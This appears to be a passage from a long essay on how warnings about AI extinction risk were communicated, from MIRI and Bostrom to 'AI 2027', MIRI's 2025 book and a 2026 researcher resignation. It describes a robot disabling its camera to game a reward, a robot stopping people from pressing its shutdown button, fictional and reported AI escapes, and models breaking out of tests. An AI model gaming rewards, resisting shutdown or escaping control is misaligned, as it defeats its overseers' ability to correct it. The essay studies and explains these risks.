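Jeff Kaufman's *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) describes some people who disliked Yudkowsky's writing. Many of the machine-learning researchers Kaufman talked to had never heard of efforts to reduce the risk from superintelligence, but one had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything associated with him, including effective altruism. This researcher called an early Yudkowsky essay on who should program the first self-improving AI the work of a crank. Kaufman himself had at first taken it for a parody. These were only a few conversations, but they show that when one person is both communicator and theorist, an embarrassing essay also discredits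 them as a theorist.

The institute's other public work was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it ran from 2006 to 2012 that reached thousands of people. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, said the money would help him hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

Muehlhauser later wrote the Open Philanthropy study that suggested early publicity might have stunted cryonics and nanotechnology. By then he had led an organisation away from publicity, which may have made him more inclined to see that pattern elsewhere.

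### The turn to mathematics

The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013).

In its strategy for that year, MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much. It also pointed out that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it could not match, had begun to warn the public about the same danger. It therefore left public outreach to people with more credibility and kept working on theory, where it thought it had the advantage.

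MIRI also chose mathematics partly for credibility. Arguments about how AI will develop rest on assumptions that many researchers reject, but a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing those assumptions or even thinking the problem matters to society. MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours of it appearing online.

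One of its problems concerned an AI system that designs its own successor. The system should first verify that whatever the successor proves will be true. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove this in general about a system with the same axioms. An AI that required such a proof could therefore accept only successors with weaker reasoning than its own. The problem can interest logicians who don't believe that AI is a threat.

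In 2017 MIRI moved on to research that involved more engineering. It kept the results private by default because it feared they could help others build dangerous systems. This made it hard for the research to earn the respect of specialists, who could not read it. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this research had "largely failed".

### *Superintelligence* and its retellings

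Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, supplied much of the prestige that MIRI lacked. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew together arguments that he, Yudkowsky and a few others had been developing for more than a decade. The book is difficult and heavily qualified. Bostrom warned in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and he phrased the title of the chapter on catastrophe as a question, "Is the default outcome doom?"

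People who recommended the book mostly left out these doubts. In August 2014 Elon Musk told his Twitter followers to read it and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Tim Urban wrote at far greater length in a two-part essay for the blog Wait But Why, published early in 2015. He explained why a very intelligent machine could have a trivial goal, told readers that experts disagreed, and invented a machine called Turry that wipes out humanity to keep practising its handwriting. Urban kept much of Bostrom's reasoning, but readers probably remember Turry better, and her story has only one ending, while the book discusses many.

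Critics also simplified Bostrom's book. Maciej Ceglowski attacked it in a talk to web developers, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He said Bostrom thought an explosion of machine intelligence "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions", which is a firmer claim than any in Bostrom's preface.

Ceglowski made a better point about the physicists at Los Alamos. Before the first atomic test, they checked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and they could trust their answer because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable equations for a superintelligent machine, so neither Bostrom nor his critics can settle the question by calculation.

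### Versions for machine-learning researchers

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, closed to journalists, for AI researchers and people worried about AI. It then published an open letter that thousands of people signed, many of them specialists. The letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. An attached paper listed problems to work on, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. Some researchers who thought *Superintelligence* far-fetched were able to sign the letter because it requested more research on reliability.

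*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) went further in the same direction. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, wrote about accidents with ordinary machine learning, using a cleaning robot as their running example. A robot working quickly might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. Amodei and his colleagues also asked how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to make it handle conditions that weren't in its training. They argued that researchers could discuss such accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence.

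*Concrete Problems* left out the most frightening claim and added problems that people could run experiments on. Nanotechnology researchers had similarly steered discussion from runaway machines to the toxicity of small particles, but they wanted to be rid of the larger fear, whereas several of the paper's authors took it seriously. Amodei later helped found Anthropic. The new version gave AI safety credibility among specialists. The drawback was that a researcher could now work on it for years without holding any view about extinction.

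Robert Miles then explained the specialists' version to the public. He was a doctoral student at the University of Nottingham when he began appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and he later made a series about *Concrete Problems* for his own channel. In a 2017 video he imagined a robot that fetches tea and has a stop button. If the robot gets a reward only for tea, it will prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it gets the same reward for being stopped, it may press the button itself, because that is quicker than making tea. Viewers learn why an obvious remedy fails, so they have a chance to understand the problem rather than just hear that it exists.

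Rational Animations, another channel, works directly from Yudkowsky's essays. In comments on a 2023 MIRI announcement, its maker said he had changed parts of one essay, with Yudkowsky's approval, because the original referred to other articles. He also invited MIRI's staff to send ideas to his writers. Darwin gave Huxley's lectures this kind of attention, but a channel that depends on daily AI news would find it hard to wait for a theorist's comments.

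### The pause letter and the TIME article

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Eight days after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

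The letter brought AI danger to more newspapers than any earlier effort, but no laboratory paused. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, interviewed some of the early signatories and found that many did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. The letter also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper that compared language models to parrots and warned against seeing minds in them. Its authors protested because the letter asked whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might replace us.

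Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, under an international agreement that governments would enforce. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and a reporter asked the White House press secretary about it.

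The sentence about airstrikes described how states might enforce a treaty, as they enforce some arms agreements. Many readers took it for a call to bomb data centres, and opponents still quote it that way. Gretta Duleba, who edited the draft and later became MIRI's communications manager, said that the organisation had not foreseen the reaction and that she was "comfortable calling that a mistake". The misreading arose because one vivid clause was easy to quote without mentioning the treaty, not because an intermediary had misstated the argument, since Yudkowsky wrote the article himself.

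### Why MIRI chose the public

MIRI began winding down its alignment research in late 2020. In 2023 it made public communication its main activity, and Malo Bourgon, who had long run its daily business, replaced Soares as chief executive. His January 2024 strategy update ranked policy first, communication in support of policy second, and research third.

MIRI said it made the change partly because it did not expect alignment research, its own or anyone else's, to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 and its predecessor had also been more capable than some MIRI staff expected. But MIRI was more hopeful about the public, and it cited the response to the TIME article and the statement on extinction risk that leading AI scientists and chief executives signed in May 2023. At a Senate forum later that year, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

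The prevailing view at MIRI had long been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only encourage people to build it faster. Duleba thought the staff had also drawn the wrong lesson from their usual audience. Arguments about extinction had "bounced off" people in technology, and MIRI had assumed that everyone else would react the same way. The public turned out to be much more receptive. Even if that result holds, receptive listeners are not necessarily well informed. People in technology may resist the argument because they are set in their ways, or because they know objections that the public does not.

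Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She also thought government advisers and AI companies most needed stronger technical evidence of the danger, and would find philosophical arguments aimed at the public less useful. Darwin had similarly urged Huxley not to spend his time on reviews, since few people could do his research. Unlike Huxley, though, MIRI's leaders no longer believed their research would work.

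In May 2024, Duleba published a communications strategy in which MIRI committed to saying bluntly that it wanted major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. People had advised MIRI to be diplomatic, save up its credibility and avoid seeming weird. It declined for three reasons: many other organisations were already being diplomatic, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI; audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them; and no milder message would persuade governments to do anything so drastic.

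The claim about private agreement is hard to check because the people concerned did not express that agreement in public. If it is true, outsiders were hearing a weaker warning than some specialists believed was justified. The second reason is more doubtful, since many politicians have succeeded by manipulating people who did not notice.

Speaking candidly can damage a speaker's credibility if they turn out to be wrong. One commenter on the 2024 update worried that if alignment seemed to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A colleague of the staff replied that people should indeed trust MIRI less in that case, and should listen instead to whichever organisation had judged the matter better. A speaker who says in advance what would count against them is more useful to listeners than one who always warns of danger. It would help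 more if MIRI also named the results that would change its mind, since most people, as the same commenter noted, can't distinguish real progress from fake.

Duleba also found it easier to explain AI danger to a good writer than to teach good writing to someone who already understood the danger. MIRI continued some outreach to technical people, partly to put itself "on trial", since only they could hold it to a high standard. It also planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for everything the book had to leave out.

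### "AI 2027"

In April 2025, before MIRI's book came out, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published a rival work, "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about how AI might surpass humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in protest a year earlier, led the project and worked out the forecasts with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind Slate Star Codex, then rewrote their material to make it readable, and the website credited him with the fun parts.

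In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. AI systems match the best human programmers in March 2027 and far exceed people at everything by the end of the year. The reader then chooses between two endings. In one, OpenBrain races against China and its AI kills everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and keeps control of its AI, but a very small group ends up with enormous power. Supplements set out the forecasts behind the plot.

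The title misled many readers about the forecast. The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, but most of them thought AI would probably take longer. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought AI had an even chance of arriving by, was 2028, and Lifland's was several years later. These views are consistent, since someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and each other year less, yet still put more than half of the probability after 2028. The story needed a specific date, and a title was too short to give the full range of probabilities.

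The most thorough critic was a physicist who blogs as titotal. In June 2025 he examined the model behind the date, which extrapolated from the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. In one version, that length doubles repeatedly and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes five months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

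In the model, AI can therefore do tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, whether it can do tasks that take an hour today or only a second. Titotal objected that the authors had given little reason for such a curve, that it fitted past data badly, and that a graph they had circulated did not come from the model.

Lifland answered in detail, accepting several errors and correcting the website, but he maintained that the forecast also rested on judgement and that the faults did not change it much. At the end of 2025 the project released a new model, which put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one. The Guardian reported this as a delay to the possible destruction of humanity.

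That exchange is a point in favour of the division of work. The forecasters had published enough for a stranger to find their mistakes, and they answered him in public. But hardly any of the exchange reached the story's wider audience, which included Vice President JD Vance and millions of viewers of a video version by 80,000 Hours. That audience got a vivid plot and a predicted year, which was the least secure part of the forecast.

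Events in 2026 make the story look less far-fetched, whatever the model's faults. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team worries in January 2027 that its AI might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how real agents escaped from OpenAI's systems onto the internet in spring 2026 and were breaking into other companies by July.

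Kokotajlo does not sharply separate forecasting from fiction. Stewart (2025), in *MIRI Newsletter 124*, quotes him recommending *Red Heart*, a thriller about Chinese AI by MIRI's Max Harms. He grouped it with "AI 2027" and *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay forecasting rapid progress, saying the three "basically form a trio".

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published MIRI's book in September 2025. They argue that companies grow modern AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece, so the companies cannot choose what it will want. They also argue that a superintelligence would end up with strange goals, have no use for people, and win any conflict with them. The middle part is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. In the last part, they call for a worldwide ban.

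The authors write that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, but the book's title leaves out these two conditions. They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole, but Jeremy Williams (2026), reviewing the book for The Earthbound Report, a blog mostly about the environment, called the title hyperbolic. The title probably helped to sell the book, but readers can't learn from it alone that the authors want superintelligence eventually, once people know how to make it safe.

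The free online supplement is longer than the book, answers objections chapter by chapter and includes a draft treaty. The book is built around parables and analogies and gives most objections little space. Clara Collier objected in Asterisk magazine that today's AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values, so they might be safer because nobody designs them. A MIRI employee replied that the book dealt with this and that three chapters of the supplement did so exhaustively. MIRI's usual answer is that a system can learn to predict what people write without wanting what they want, just as a sober actor can play a drunk.

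Stephen Schneider had recommended a similar arrangement, with a longer version backing up the short one. Unlike Drexler and Sagan, MIRI published both at once. The longer version, a supplement, has more arguments and replies but about the same certainty, and it relies on instrumental convergence with a confidence that Thorstad disputes.

Specialists disagreed about the book. Bengio and the geneticist George Church praised it. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also worries about AI, thought it treated any imperfect alignment as catastrophic. Collier found it less coherent than the authors' earlier work. She also complained that their conclusions were the same as in 2008, when Yudkowsky expected a quite different kind of AI. The MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on how developers built the AI.

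Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument to respond to, and took MIRI's book for the public as the closest thing to one. They had expected evidence and objected that the book offered parables instead. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the matter, but other readers made the same complaint. Because technical opponents chose this book to refute, it had to serve as a statement of the theory as well as a popular account.

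MIRI published another free statement of its case, *The Problem*, and met similar resistance from people much closer to its views. One commenter thought the argument relied on AI improving extremely fast once it neared human level. He would have been less critical if MIRI had argued only that AI was extremely dangerous and survival uncertain.

General reviewers were just as divided. David Shariatmadari recommended the book in The Guardian, while Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in The New York Times. The book reached number seven on the Times nonfiction list, and Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. MIRI still spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned (MIRI 2025).

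MIRI also reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, and that strangers now seemed more aware of the danger. These are impressions from people who wanted the book to succeed, though MIRI said it was too early to judge confidently. In the same fundraising appeal, MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which of its arguments worked, more than two years after it had begun addressing the public.

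### Video makers, campaigns and their funders

For 2026, MIRI planned to write less new material and to help other people warn their own audiences. Its communications team had grown from five people to thirteen by March, according to 4o4 AI's *MIRI Newsletter 125*. It also started a news service covering jobs, privacy and other everyday worries about AI. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI said it hoped readers who came for those subjects would then consider the longer-term danger. This approach is gentler than its 2024 strategy, though MIRI was open about its purpose.

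The documentary *The AI Doc* sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days in American cinemas. Two MIRI staff members were interviewed for the film, but MIRI had no other part in making it. MIRI promoted the film and wrote questions and answers to cover points it wished the film had explained in more detail.

In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a film for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a reader of the forum LessWrong, complained that the film never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone. Viewers would agree that extinction was bad, but they already knew that. An advertisement can send people to a website for the argument, but this one tried to alarm viewers before they understood it, whereas MIRI's own strategy was to make policymakers "actually get it".

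MIRI also helped pay for the Berkeley bootcamp for video makers in July. The organisers told participants that they did not have to post about AI, because they wanted creators whose audiences trusted them. They also hoped to call on any who became famous. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the resulting videos and saw none that argued against taking the risk of extinction seriously, though the organisers said they would welcome one.

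The bootcamp's best result for public understanding concerned data centres' water use rather than extinction. Andy Masley had written a long and influential essay arguing that popular claims about this water use were wrong, and it received 452 likes. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator at the bootcamp, made a TikTok video on the same subject that got more than six million views, then made a second to add nuance. He was willing to defend AI companies against a false charge, which should make his warnings about them more believable.

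ControlAI, the British campaign group, paid for an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Its presenter, Hank Green, wrote in a statement for a Washington Post article that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", but wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. An established creator can lend a campaign his audience and some of his credibility without sharing its beliefs. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute called for the same in a short statement published in October 2025. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* describes the statement's aim as creating common knowledge, so that people who hold this view see how many others do too.

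A few rich donors pay for much of this. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has the largest total on MIRI's *Top Contributors*, at $15.9 million. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, follows with $5.4 million and also made by far the largest gift to the Future of Life Institute. MIRI had wondered whether the people who funded its mathematics would pay for publicity. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million in its 2025 appeal, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz then gave $10 million.

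Opponents have criticised the movement's funding. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". Others say that the movement favours Anthropic. Moskovitz did invest early in the company, but MIRI wants all work on frontier AI to stop, including Anthropic's.

Sacks is right that a few donors have spent heavily to spread this message, and viewers of a sponsored video are entitled to know who paid for it. But the donors can't be the main cause of the distrust. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships.

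## Case history: AI researchers who warn the public themselves

Since 2023, several people who build AI systems have warned the public in their own words, usually as they left a job. No scriptwriter or presenter simplified the case for them, so they were responsible for any conditions they left out. They mostly gave no argument and asked people to believe them because of who they were.

### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

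Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind nearly all modern AI. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told The New York Times he had once thought general AI was decades away but had since shortened his estimate. Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

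Hinton's warning was informative because he had worked on neural networks for most of his life before raising an alarm. But his expertise is in how networks learn, which is only part of the question of whether people would lose control of a machine smarter than they are. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks the fear is badly overblown, so people can't choose between the two views on credentials alone.

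On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics had attacked the details of the pause letter two months earlier, but this statement had few details to dispute. Researchers who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside those who put it at 50%. Because the statement gave no reasoning, journalists had little to distort, but readers couldn't learn from it why the signatories were concerned.

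The warnings made headlines around the world, but they don't seem to have made Americans more afraid of extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question in November, 43% were. The April poll is an imperfect baseline because it came less than two weeks after the pause letter and days after Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Those may already have raised the figure.

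In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* compared surveys from 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two, so the increase can't be attributed to Hinton's warnings. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that in November 2023 only 18% of Britons said they thought first of humanity's survival when they thought about AI, essentially the same as earlier that year. Half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs.

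### The resignations from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had jointly led a team that worked on controlling superintelligent AI. Leike wrote on X that safety "culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", had left OpenAI a month earlier.

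Leike was an alignment researcher writing about alignment, and he complained about behavior by his employer that outsiders could not easily have discovered. Few public communicators could have supplied either the expertise or the information. His post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about a million views in two days.

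### Jacob Coxon's thread

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his accusation that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He expected that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power.

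Coxon also wrote that those building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives admitted their fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. In his account, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but thought they had to get there first because no rival would act responsibly. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and asked other researchers to consider whether to continue their work. Fortune (2026) complained that he gave the general public nothing to do.

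Most of the thread is about what insiders believe and how their companies behave. Coxon explains little about why a superintelligent system might harm people.

The first post spread faster than any earlier warning of its kind. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than 115 million views on 9 September. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, put the total at 169 million by 13 September, which is about 28 times as many as Leike's. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of views is not the number of people. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) nevertheless reported for the Associated Press that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The count for the first post also doesn't show how many people read the other six.

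Coxon had help spreading his message, as people with announcements normally do, but nobody rewrote it. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

### His colleagues' replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

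Coxon's time limit was the end of the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, attributed the ten-year limit to Coxon, and paddo's summary attributed the end-of-decade limit to Hubinger.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, with no calculation behind it that others could check. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when the question was about losing control. The survey questions had no time limit, so Hubinger's 10% chance within ten years is a more alarming estimate than a 10% chance at any time.

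The replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe, since his colleagues could have denied it but instead confirmed it. They are much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company and had presumably heard many of the same arguments, so their views are not independent. Anthropic has also always attracted people who worry about AI. Its most senior employees include people who founded it or joined early because of that worry, which may explain Marks's observation just as well as anything they have learned since.

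### What Coxon was an expert on

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, before its developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. He saw up close how fast models were improving and heard what his colleagues said about it, but the work did not make him a specialist in alignment or in forecasting how a superintelligent system would behave.

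Journalists and bloggers usually credited him with something broader. Axios counted him among people who had "seen AI's peak capabilities up close". In the popular newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Hopkins (2026) called pretraining "the deep end", where people actually build these systems. Both descriptions are fair, but they encourage readers to treat someone who helps build AI as an authority on whether it will kill them, much as the physicists who built the atomic bomb gained an audience for their views on world government. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) identified him as a member of the pretraining team, though a general reader may not know how that team's work differs from safety work. None of this coverage directly measures what the millions who saw the post thought his job was.

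Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months, and had spent most of his three years in the field at OpenAI. His account of Anthropic's culture therefore drew on less experience there than Hubinger, Marks and Benton had. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. The thread gave a harsher impression by charging that neither company was acting responsibly.

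### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg points out that more senior and better-credentialed people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. He thinks Coxon had better timing. In 2023, Hinton had little public anger about AI to build on. By September 2026, most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, largely because they worried about electricity bills.

Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is no reason to trust Coxon more than Hinton. Paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed the story. The summer's news had also prepared the audience. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real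 computer systems.

All of these explanations fit, and one viral thread can't show which mattered most. But if credentials determined reach, Coxon probably wouldn't have reached more people than Hinton and Leike. A movement that recruits more famous scientists may therefore not repeat Coxon's success.

### Amodei agrees, up to a point

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes his view that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment research. In an interview with CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he accused the industry of lying about the risks for too long. He told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree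 with him."

Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about what to do about it. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon thought it was wrong for a private company to launch self-improving superintelligence on its own authority. Under Amodei's plan, as paddo describes it, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. A television viewer who heard only that Amodei agreed with Coxon would have missed this disagreement.

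Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Amodei may sincerely want every company to slow down together but be unwilling to slow down much alone. Coxon had objected to the same reasoning when he resigned.

### The polls that followed

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of the thread and just after Amodei's essay. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, with 17% calling it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that only 22% thought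 the risk very small or nonexistent. On the pace of development, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted companies to continue.

The 17% appear much surer than Hubinger, whose published estimate was "greater than 10%". Some of them may have meant only that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity, not that it will.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, the danger closer to Coxon's warning. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, Scripps News reported on 8 October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

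People can also say they fear extinction without worrying about it much. In 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% thought the same about an act of God and 25% about an alien invasion.

Showing that a warning raised poll figures requires asking the same question before and after it, and few of the autumn results have a suitable earlier figure. One exception is Quinnipiac, which found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But Coxon warned about extinction, which might frighten people without changing what they think of AI in their daily lives.

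YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes a more relevant comparison, between 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. But much else changed in those three years. AI systems became far more capable, and President Trump embraced the industry and dismissed talk of extinction, which may have influenced his supporters.

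In Britain, YouGov asked on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after that week's warnings. Well before the thread, 75% had already told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but that question was worded differently, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five were not fans of the AI giants, but people can dislike those companies for many reasons besides the risk of extinction.

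The polls therefore don't show how much the thread changed public opinion. They also didn't measure whether its readers could explain the danger better than before, or whether speaking out made scientists seem less trustworthy. Experiments on scientists as advocates test the effect on trust more directly.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" because many people suspect such warnings are. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company whose leaders call its product dangerous enough to end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. It might also welcome regulation if it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Nolan, Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion.

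The dispute began before the thread. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had suggested that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI, and Amodei angrily denied this (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied with a long post defending how the company talked about risk and regulation (Fortune, 2026).

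The objection that these warnings are advertising for AI companies is weak against people who gave something up to speak. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, but calling the company irresponsible was unlikely to raise their price. Hinton left Google, and Bengio is a university professor. The warning also can't have started as advertising for these companies, since Yudkowsky turned to the alignment problem around 2003, twelve years before OpenAI existed.

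Doubts about sincerity are harder to dismiss in the case of chief executives, who can issue warnings and keep building AI. Anthropic listed the end of humanity among the risk factors in its share prospectus, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. This is weak evidence that the warning is sincere, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but lawyers also include remote dangers in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

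If the warnings were meant to make the public like AI companies, they failed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than Coxon's thread, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Investors might react differently, because they care about how much money a powerful product will make.

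In Politico's poll, only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders warned about AI to make their products look powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders believed what they said. This is compatible with the low trust Quinnipiac found, since people can believe an executive is frightened and still not want him in charge of the technology. The leaders could also be sincere but wrong, and a company can profit from a warning even if it is true.

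### What followed in politics

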